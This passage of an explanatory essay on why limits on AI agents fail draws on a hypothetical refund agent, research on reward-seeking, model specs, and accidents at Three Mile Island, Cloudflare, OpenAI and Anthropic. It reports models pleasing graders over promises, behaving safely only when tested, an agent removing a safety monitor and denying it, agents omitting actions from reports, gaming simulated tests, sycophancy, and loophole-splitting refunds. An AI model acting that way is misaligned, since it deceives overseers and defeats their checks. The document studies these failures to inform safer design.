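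The gaps are more informative than the individual rates, because both sets of documents made the early copy break fewer promises than before, possibly by making honesty more prominent. The experiment used unfinished models, so it does not show how the released o3 behaved.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further reinforcement learning, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. If they are right, varied training might favour reward-seeking more than narrow training does.

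If a model makes 10,000 practice attempts at one kind of puzzle, a trick that works only on that puzzle can be useful 10,000 times. If the attempts cover 1,000 kinds of puzzle, each such trick is useful in only ten attempts, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward could help in all 10,000, provided it raises scores and carries over from one puzzle to the next. Careful checking and honesty might carry over too, so variety could also strengthen good habits if the graders consistently rewarded them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which would let researchers test arguments like this one quantitatively.

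The evidence that reward-seeking grows in practice is mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Meinke writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but this result suggests that the trend depends on the model or how it is trained.

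There are signs of related behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic found internal traces of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. The shop's managers could easily miss such a change if they watched only complaints closed per hour.

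### Whether trained values hold

Developers usually give the models they release further training in how to behave, guided by documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes the conduct the company wants. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that models trained to follow instructions have reasonably good values and are arguably better-intentioned than the median person. The claim covers only situations close to those the models trained on, and the post argues that the greatest risk arises during the reinforcement learning that follows instruction training.

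Reinforcement learning can also target good conduct directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that had rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the benefits spread to subjects outside the training and to separate alignment tests. The model also became harder to prompt into adopting a bad persona. The results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien think their training data may not have been good enough, or newer models may have had less room to improve. Bad conduct can spread in a similar way, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

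This is evidence against the idea that models must be indifferent to everything outside the task. But a competent reward-seeker would also score highly on an alignment test. In an earlier study that Højmark and colleagues cite, alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. A stronger test of the values account would apply Højmark and colleagues' two-copy method before and after training like Samyani and Jozdien's. If the training had instilled values rather than information about what graders reward, the gap in the grader's favour should shrink.

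### Failing like faulty machinery

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the noise account by having models attempt the same questions many times. They divide a model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

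For a customer who is owed £40, three versions of the refund agent might have these errors:

| Refund paid | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always £60 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| £20 or £60, equally often | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| £40 or £80, equally often | 400 | 400 | 0.5 |

The version that always pays £60 looks like an optimiser with the wrong objective. When the other version pays £20 or £60, its average payment is correct, though no individual payment is.

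Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence in models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They grouped the questions by how long the models spent reasoning, except on programming tasks, where they counted actions instead. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting.

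Questions that take longer also tend to be harder, which could explain the pattern. So for each science question, the researchers compared attempts longer than the median with shorter ones. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The researchers found the same for programming tasks with more actions. But length itself may not be the cause, since a larger reasoning budget made most of the models slightly less incoherent.

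Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, they were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. A model can become less coherent while its total error falls, because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. For example, if bias² fell from 400 to 25 and variance fell from 100 to 75, total error would drop from 500 to 100 while error-incoherence rose from 0.2 to 0.75.

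These results make it less likely that a model failing at a long task is steadily pursuing some hidden goal. They are weaker evidence against an indifferent optimiser like the one in the bottle factory, because the tasks had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, no serious mismatch between the training objective and what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that where such a mismatch exists, it will cause most of the remaining errors as models improve and their other errors disappear. For example, a refund agent that had stopped paying random amounts might still pay everyone.

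The models they tested are also well behind the best current ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes present-day misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to the pursuit of good results in training and evaluations. If that is right, the noise account may become less accurate over time.

A single model may also fit different accounts in different settings. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing models as collections of patterns that particular contexts activate, instead of looking for one underlying goal. The same model might be considerate in conversation, chase test results when it writes code, and lose track of what it is doing in a very long task.

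### Choosing curbs under each account

If the pursuit account is right, the shop cannot expect its agent to respect a limit that isn't part of the score, so the payment software itself has to block forbidden refunds. The shop could also improve the score, but the agent would then exploit whatever the new one left out. Spot checks would help mainly if the agent could not predict which cases a supervisor would check.

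An agent with good values needs less constraint and more information. Telling it never to pay a refund without an order record might prevent most bad refunds, and if it had a button for asking a supervisor, it would use it in unfamiliar cases. It would still need approval steps for cases far from its training, where those values may not hold.

Repetition and short tasks help reduce errors from noise. Suppose each check has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a claim. If the shop runs three checks and pays only when at least two approve, the chance of a wrong payment falls to 2.8 percent. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues similarly found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Three copies of an agent that pays everyone would all approve the claim. The repeated checks also have to come before the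 payment, since payments can't be averaged the way answers can.

Some curbs are useful under all three accounts. A cap of £500 an hour limits the loss whether the agent is chasing its score, misjudging an unfamiliar case or making random mistakes. So do narrow access to data and tools, a working off switch, and a delay during which the shop can cancel a payment. The shop also needs the surrounding software to record what the agent does, because the agents in the meltdown study often left things out of their own reports.

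Stopping any run that takes far more steps than usual would also work against both pursuit and noise. Jha and colleagues found that runs with meltdowns were longer on average than other runs with errors. But errors generally made runs two to three times as long, including many in which the agent was solving the problem safely. In their preliminary analysis, a limit on steps could not prevent meltdowns without making the agents much less useful.

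## Why the limits are hard to specify

The limit on steps failed because no single number separated dangerous runs from useful ones. Other curbs can fail because their rules omit a case, contain a loophole, set a threshold too high or too low, or conflict with each other.

### Four difficulties with the refund agent

Suppose a customer writes that the handle came off her saucepan and boiling water burned her arm. The refund agent refunds £40 to the card she paid with and closes the complaint. This breaks none of the shop's rules, but the shop should have stopped selling the saucepan. The managers were thinking about money when they wrote the rules, so they left out injuries. A list of hazards would have helped them only if it included burns.

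A loophole lets the agent obey a rule while defeating its purpose. A supervisor must approve any refund above £100, so when a customer wants £396 back for a set of pans, the agent pays four refunds of £99. The shop could apply the limit to each order, but the customer may have placed four orders. It could apply the limit to each customer, but one person can open several accounts. This can happen without the agent planning it, because splitting refunds closes complaints faster, so the tuning program will keep any version of the instructions that happens to do it.

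Thresholds are hard to set even when nobody is trying to evade them. Suppose the shop receives 950 honest claims and 50 false ones a week, and a supervisor takes six minutes to check each claim above the threshold.

| Approval needed above | Honest claims delayed | False claims paid unchecked | Supervisors' time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 550 | 5 | 59.5 hours |
| £100 | 120 | 30 | 14 hours |
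| £300 | 10 | 48 | 1.2 hours |

With a £20 threshold, checking takes up most of the two supervisors' week, while with a £300 threshold they see only two of the 50 false claims. A £100 threshold seems a fair compromise only while dishonest customers don't know about it. Once they hear about it and start claiming £99, all 50 false claims go through, and the supervisors still spend 12 hours a week checking honest ones.

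Rules can also conflict. Suppose the agent can send refunds only to the card that paid, the shop also promises every refund within 14 days, and a customer has closed her card account. The agent has to break one of these rules. The managers could rank their rules, but 20 rules make 190 pairs, and the right ranking for a pair may vary from case to case. The card rule should probably take priority if the customer opened her shop account yesterday, but not if she has shopped there for ten years and can prove who she is.

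### How people manage with incomplete contracts

Employers have long had these problems with human workers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, some facts can't be proved to a court, and drafting takes time and money. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas to be delivered next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. The parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten.

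Some gaps are deliberate. People may leave a matter open because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then.

Incomplete contracts still work because other institutions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Somebody later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she expects that she would lose money or her job, or feel ashamed, if she broke it. Lawyers call this kind of unwritten obligation an implied term. These terms are supplied by courts in lawsuits and by custom the rest of the time.

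A general instruction to disturb as little as possible would not be enough to guide a robot carrying boxes past a vase. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care if the vase broke. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine would have to predict what a community would condemn in each situation and count that condemnation against the action.

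Language models have become much better since 2018 at predicting what people will condemn, because they learn from huge amounts of text in which people praise and blame one another. It is much less certain whether they treat condemnation as a reason not to act, as the meltdown and reward-seeking experiments showed. Fines and dismissal help keep human workers in line, but the shop can't fine its agent.

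Economists also warn that if a worker has one task that is easy to measure and another that isn't, strong rewards for the first will draw effort away from the second. This is a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary rather than by their pupils' test scores. The shop could similarly rate all versions of the agent that close at least ten complaints an hour as equally good, so that a version would gain nothing by skipping investigations to close more.

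Another option is to score the agent on the shop's profits, the equivalent of what economists call selling the firm to the agent. An agent that paid everyone would then score badly. But this would protect customers only as far as mistreating them costs the shop money.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe badly specified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The same is true of gaps in contracts, yet economies still rely on them. Those gaps do the most damage when nothing outside the contract fills them.

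### How much information a safe objective needs

If nothing else fills the gaps, the designer has to put everything into the objective. Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum amount of information this takes. In their model, a designer values each possible outcome at a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a full future history, such as every prompt, data file and log that a coding agent will ever see. The designer conveys some information about these values, and the agent builds a proxy objective from it. The agent, which knows its environment thoroughly, then chooses the plan with the highest expected score on the proxy.

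Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing a robot's performance with that of two hypothetical robots. The first is untrained and has no information about the world or what people want, so it will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent but has a random objective, and it would do much worse because it would rearrange the world to suit that objective. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold chosen between these two levels. By this definition, a catastrophe might involve no deaths, only results well below those of a machine that does nothing useful.

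In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the settings that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could patch the objective to rule this out, but there are too many other possible failures to list.

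Their first theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's values:

information ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here v is the safety threshold. The baseline, b, is the average value that results from the best random objective, plus half a standard deviation. The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If this average differs between outcomes, p is the highest one.

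The minimum grows as p shrinks because the designer has to describe more good outcomes for the agent, in case one turns out to be impossible. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the designer has to describe roughly a million of them.

With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the part in square brackets comes to about 2.33 bits.

| Attainability | Minimum information |
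|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 233 bits, or about 29 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes |

The smallest of these would fit in a few words of text, and the middle one is smaller than most photographs. The result therefore depends heavily on attainability, which nobody knows how to measure for a real deployment. The baseline term matters much less. Reducing the baseline from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises the minimum only about eightfold, while reducing attainability by the same factor multiplies the minimum by ten billion.

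Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might need terabytes to specify one outcome, and that its contingency plan might include millions or billions of outcomes. They reasonably call this prohibitive. But for the bracketed expression to reach terabytes, the baseline term would have to be extremely small.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are far less independent. Someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will almost certainly object to one on Tuesday.

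A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. Different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, reaching any outcome in a group is no easier than reaching a particular one.

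The minimum is much lower at the opposite extreme. Suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, and each independently has a one in a million chance of being attainable. The agent can almost certainly reach at least one, so p is close to 1 and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. "The lights stay on all winter" covers a vast number of possible histories, and a capable agent could surely bring about some of them. The case for an impossibly long safe objective therefore depends on how people's preferences group outcomes together. A safe objective could still be long, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

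The theorems apply only to objectives that score outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. They don't cover training an agent to imitate human actions, letting it keep learning what people want as it works, or limiting its power. Marklund and colleagues recommend the last of these on the basis of a third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law". It shows that if several uninformed plans look equally good beforehand but could turn out differently, some proxy and some strength of optimisation will do better than those plans, however little information the designer conveys. In this theorem, a penalty discourages the agent from moving away from the uninformed plans, and a larger penalty makes the agent weaker.

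The shop's cap of £500 an hour is a crude limit of this sort. But the theorem proves only that a suitable strength exists for some well-chosen proxy. The shop can't use it to determine whether its own proxy is suitable or whether the cap should be £500 or £50, so the problem of thresholds remains.

### Objectives that are nearly right

A designer who can't fully specify an objective might train an agent and then test whether its values are accurate enough. But an agent that misjudges only the worst state can pass the test, as the earlier example from Cross and colleagues showed. The test has to become stricter as the number of states grows. Twenty railway switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. If people consider none of them perfect, an agent that misjudges only the worst setting would pass even a test with a limit of one error in a million.

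In a world that varies continuously, no test that samples an agent's values across many states, without checking the worst state directly, is strict enough to make a strong optimiser safe. For example, a test might reject an agent unless its values are within 0.01 of people's values in all but a billionth of the states sampled. An agent's values could match people's exactly except for a spike at the worst possible state, which gives that state the highest score. However strict the test is, the spike can be thin enough for the agent to pass, and a strong enough optimiser will still bring about that state.

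Including everything people care about doesn't guarantee safety either. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. More expensive ingredients mean better meals but fewer of them. If the agent trades the two off very differently from the owner, it may serve as many cheap meals as it can and give up satisfaction completely. The size of the error matters a lot, since giving two attributes half their proper weight did little harm in the earlier social media example.

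Cross and colleagues concede that the spike is not a very natural function. Estimating the risk that training would produce one requires knowing how probable each possible objective is after training. Training may favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Their results are a good reason not to treat a high score on sampled cases as proof of safety, but sampling is still worthwhile because ordinary errors are probably far more common than thin spikes.

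### Written rules for language models

AI companies write many of their limits in ordinary language. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which such rules give poor guidance. They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. From the about 5.5 million possible pairs, they drew 150,000 at random and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wanted a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely save 50 percent on IT costs.

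Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then rated each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Disagreement was measured by the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for whichever value divided the models more. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

Five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same published specification. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, checked the answers against that specification. An answer failed if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

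| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one OpenAI model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed on 0.7 percent of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most. If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may well be at fault. But even where the models disagreed most, at least one gave an acceptable answer about nine times in ten, so it was usually possible to follow the specification. The researchers designed the requests to cause trouble, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

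Several of the individual cases resemble the refund agent's problems. OpenAI's specification told models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricted dangerous information, so a model could break a rule whether it helped with or refused a request that had both legitimate and harmful uses. Some limits were too tight. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller models did not refuse. The specification also had gaps. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges rated all these answers equally compliant.

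The judges often disagreed with one another too. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the curriculum because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not oversights.

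### From detailed rules to judgement

OpenAI has since given general principles a larger role. In October 2026, it reorganised its specification around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company also retired much of its detailed style guidance and wrote a new section on using context, such as past conversations, to work out what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

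The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The strictest principles are the same, and the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, is essentially the same. He still considers the document a set of rules for action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character.

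Principles do help with cases that specific rules omit. An instruction to minimise harm covers the customer with the burned arm, even if nobody considered saucepan accidents when writing it. The new version also tells models not to get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would arguably rule out the four refunds of £99.

Mowshowitz points out that the five values a model is meant to weigh often conflict, and that a chain of command is better at settling a dispute between a user and a developer than a conflict between honesty and care. Worked examples could show a model how to make such choices, but he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases.

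Side effects are among the things an objective leaves out. The rule about controlling and communicating them has moved from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real, even if a task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

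### Whether models can infer what people mean

Wiener's bottle factory could not infer what its owner wanted, but a modern language model usually can, so many of these difficulties might seem out of date. A model asked to plan a route for the boxes would probably mention the vase. It would also infer that a manager who limits refunds to £100 does not want four refunds of £99.

This is a good reply to the problem of omission, and it suggests that current AI is not much like the literal-minded genie. But a model can understand a limit without giving it enough weight. The late copy of o3 that broke most of its promises to please its grader probably understood what a promise was. Constantin reports that a week before the new specification came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The company also admits that its models "do not yet fully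 reflect" the specification.

Sometimes people have not decided what they want, so a model cannot infer it. The shop's managers may never have considered how many honest customers they would delay to stop one false claim. A model that picks a threshold is making that decision for them, however well it understands them. The new specification, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It advises the model to point out what people may have overlooked and let them choose. That seems right, but someone has to be available to answer, and the agent has to wait until they do.

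In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post about an earlier version of the spec, Mowshowitz accepts that language models are good at doing what people mean and that this helps. But he doubts that it is enough to avoid the trouble that recurs in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with built-in laws.

Inferred limits are also hard to check. If three capable models can't agree on whether an answer followed a written principle, a supervisor will struggle to tell whether the agent respected an unwritten one. The payment software, by contrast, can check a cap of £500 an hour by addition. The shop would therefore be wise to set exact limits for money, where it can count the losses, and rely on the agent's judgement for things like burned arms, where no list of rules could cover every case.

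## How working parts combine into large failures

A cap on refunds guards only against the shop paying out too much. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have their worst accidents when several small faults, each easy to handle separately, occur together and affect one another in a way nobody expected.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory uses two properties of a system: interactive complexity (how much its parts affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways) and tight coupling (how little slack is between them). In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article on the theory, Perrow illustrates complexity by comparing an assembly line with a chemical plant. The assembly line is what he calls a linear system, and when a machine in the middle breaks, the effects are easy to follow. In the plant, waste heat from one stage may warm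 an earlier one, so a fault can cause trouble in a part of the plant that seems unconnected to it.

In a tightly coupled system, the steps cannot wait and must happen in a fixed order, and the only spare parts or staff available are those the designers provided. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. For example, a university whose lecturer falls ill can find a substitute or teach the topic next month. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

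Perrow sorts systems by both properties:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A system accident happens when several failures interact in a way no one anticipated. Perrow expects these accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity makes the failures hard to understand and tight coupling leaves no time to work them out. By contrast, engineers may be unable to stop a dam from failing, but they can at least see what is happening.

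Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare. Ordinary component failures cause far more accidents. He does not count the Chernobyl explosion or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as true system accidents, because he thinks they came from large, avoidable mistakes.

The two properties also require opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, staff on the spot need freedom to act, because only they can make sense of small, unusual failures. But a tightly coupled system needs quick orders from someone at the centre, who alone can see the whole system. Perrow found no clear way to do both without an expensive redesign.

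### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* gives the sequence. About a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably caused a false signal, which stopped two pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had closed the valves on the pumps' pipes two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators to the closed valves. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

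All four faults occurred within thirteen seconds. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes. Another gauge indicated that part of the system was about to overfill, so the operators followed standard procedure and cut back the emergency water supply, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

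The operators got much of the blame. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's reply: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The maintenance workers knew that they had closed the valves, and whoever designed the light presumably knew that it showed the signal rather than the valve's position. The operators didn't have either fact in the first few minutes, when they needed both.

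### Accidents with no broken part

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks that many accidents, unlike Perrow's system accidents, do not start with failures. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. By these definitions, a chemical plant can be very reliable at producing chemicals and still be unsafe because it poisons its neighbours.

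The main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As it descended towards Mars, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the engine software would affect each other.

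The kitchen shop could have an accident of this kind. Suppose the courier loses a customer's saucepan and the refund agent rightly gives her money back. The stock program, which treats every refund as a return, adds one saucepan to the stock. The website then sells this nonexistent saucepan to a second customer. When it doesn't arrive, the agent refunds him too, and the stock program adds another. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, although every program is doing what its specification requires.

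Adding backup parts, which engineers call redundancy, would not help here, because a second stock program would count the same missing saucepan. Like the shop's repeated checks on a claim, redundancy works best against random, independent errors. If each of two seals leaks on one launch in 100, and the leaks are independent, both will leak on one launch in 10,000. But if cold weather also makes both leak together on one launch in 1,000, a double leak becomes about eleven times as likely. Leveson and colleagues write that Challenger's managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because the shuttle had backup seals. The first seal failed and caused its backup to fail.

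### A protective limit that took websites down

Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, it failed for about three hours, and people trying to reach those sites saw error pages. The company explained why in a report published the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

The trouble began at 11:05, when Cloudflare was changing the permissions on a database to improve security. Each query would now run under the account of the user who made it. As a side effect, users could see descriptions of some underlying tables as well as the main ones. One program regularly queried the database for a list of a table's columns without specifying which set of tables to search, so after the change the list contained duplicates.

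That program produced the "feature file" for a machine-learning model that estimates whether each visitor to a website is a person or a bot. The model normally used about 60 features, or traits, to make this estimate. The duplicates pushed the file above the traffic software's limit of 200 features, and the software crashed. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so either the file already held more entries than the model used or it grew by much more than Cloudflare says.

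The limit of 200 features was itself a curb that kept the bot detector from using unlimited memory, and it was more than three times the usual number. But the programmers had not specified what the software should do when a file exceeded the limit. It could have kept using the previous file, which was only a few minutes old. Instead, an unhandled error crashed it.

Safety devices have caused accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966. A piece of metal that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant.

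Some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. Websites that blocked bots would therefore have turned away many real people, a milder failure than the crash but harder to notice.

Fast distribution made the fault worse. Cloudflare sends a new feature file to its whole network every few minutes because bot operators change their tactics quickly. Testing the file on a few machines first would probably have revealed the problem, but it would also have slowed the response to new bots.

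The fault was also hard to understand. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to go down too, which made an attack seem more likely. An automated test detected the trouble at 11:31, but staff did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

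Cloudflare's report does not discuss what individual people knew, but it gives a fair idea of who could have foreseen each link:

| Link | Who could have known |
|---|---|
| The new permissions produced duplicates | The database engineers, if they had looked for queries that relied on the old permissions |
| The duplicates went into the feature file | The author of the program that built the file, which had no check for them |
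| A file above the limit caused a crash | The programmers of the traffic software, if they had tested a file with 201 features |
| The bad file reached the whole network | The designers of the release process |

None of these facts was especially obscure, but to foresee the outage, somebody would have had to connect a change in database permissions with a memory limit in the traffic software. Some of Cloudflare's planned repairs do not depend on anyone making that connection. The company will check the files it generates as strictly as files from users and add more switches for turning features off quickly. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, reported another outage on 5 December.

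### An update that pleased its testers

The bot detector's model worked normally until the faulty file arrived, but in an accident at OpenAI in April 2025, the model itself behaved badly. The company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too inclined to please users. The new version flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

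OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

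Changes that are harmless separately can add up to a failure. Suppose that training compares an honest answer with a flattering one, and the main signal puts the honest answer 3 points ahead. Two changes, tested separately, each give the flattering answer 2 extra points, so the honest answer still wins by 1 in each test. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 1, and training makes flattery more common. Both tests were accurate, but neither could have revealed a problem that appears only when the changes are combined.

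OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but no launch test measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard test results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

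The trial was a weak check for this fault because it measured things like thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on those ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. The trial could therefore fail for the same reason as the training, much as cold weather could affect both of the shuttle's seals. The testers' judgement was less closely tied to the new reward, but OpenAI gave it too little weight.

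This accident unfolded more slowly than Cloudflare's. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By Perrow's standards, the coupling was fairly loose, because staff had time to think and an older model to go back to, but users could still get bad advice for several days.

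### A sealed test with an open connection

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described three of them. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth, from January.

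In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic uses these tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it, so the models ran without the safeguards that block such behaviour in released products. This was safe only if nothing in the tests could reach the outside world.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the machines had a working internet connection that neither company knew about. Either could have discovered it by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The error was unintentional, but it gave the models a reason to treat any real system they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic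 also did not specify in the instructions which systems the models could attack, and one fictional company had the same name as a real one.

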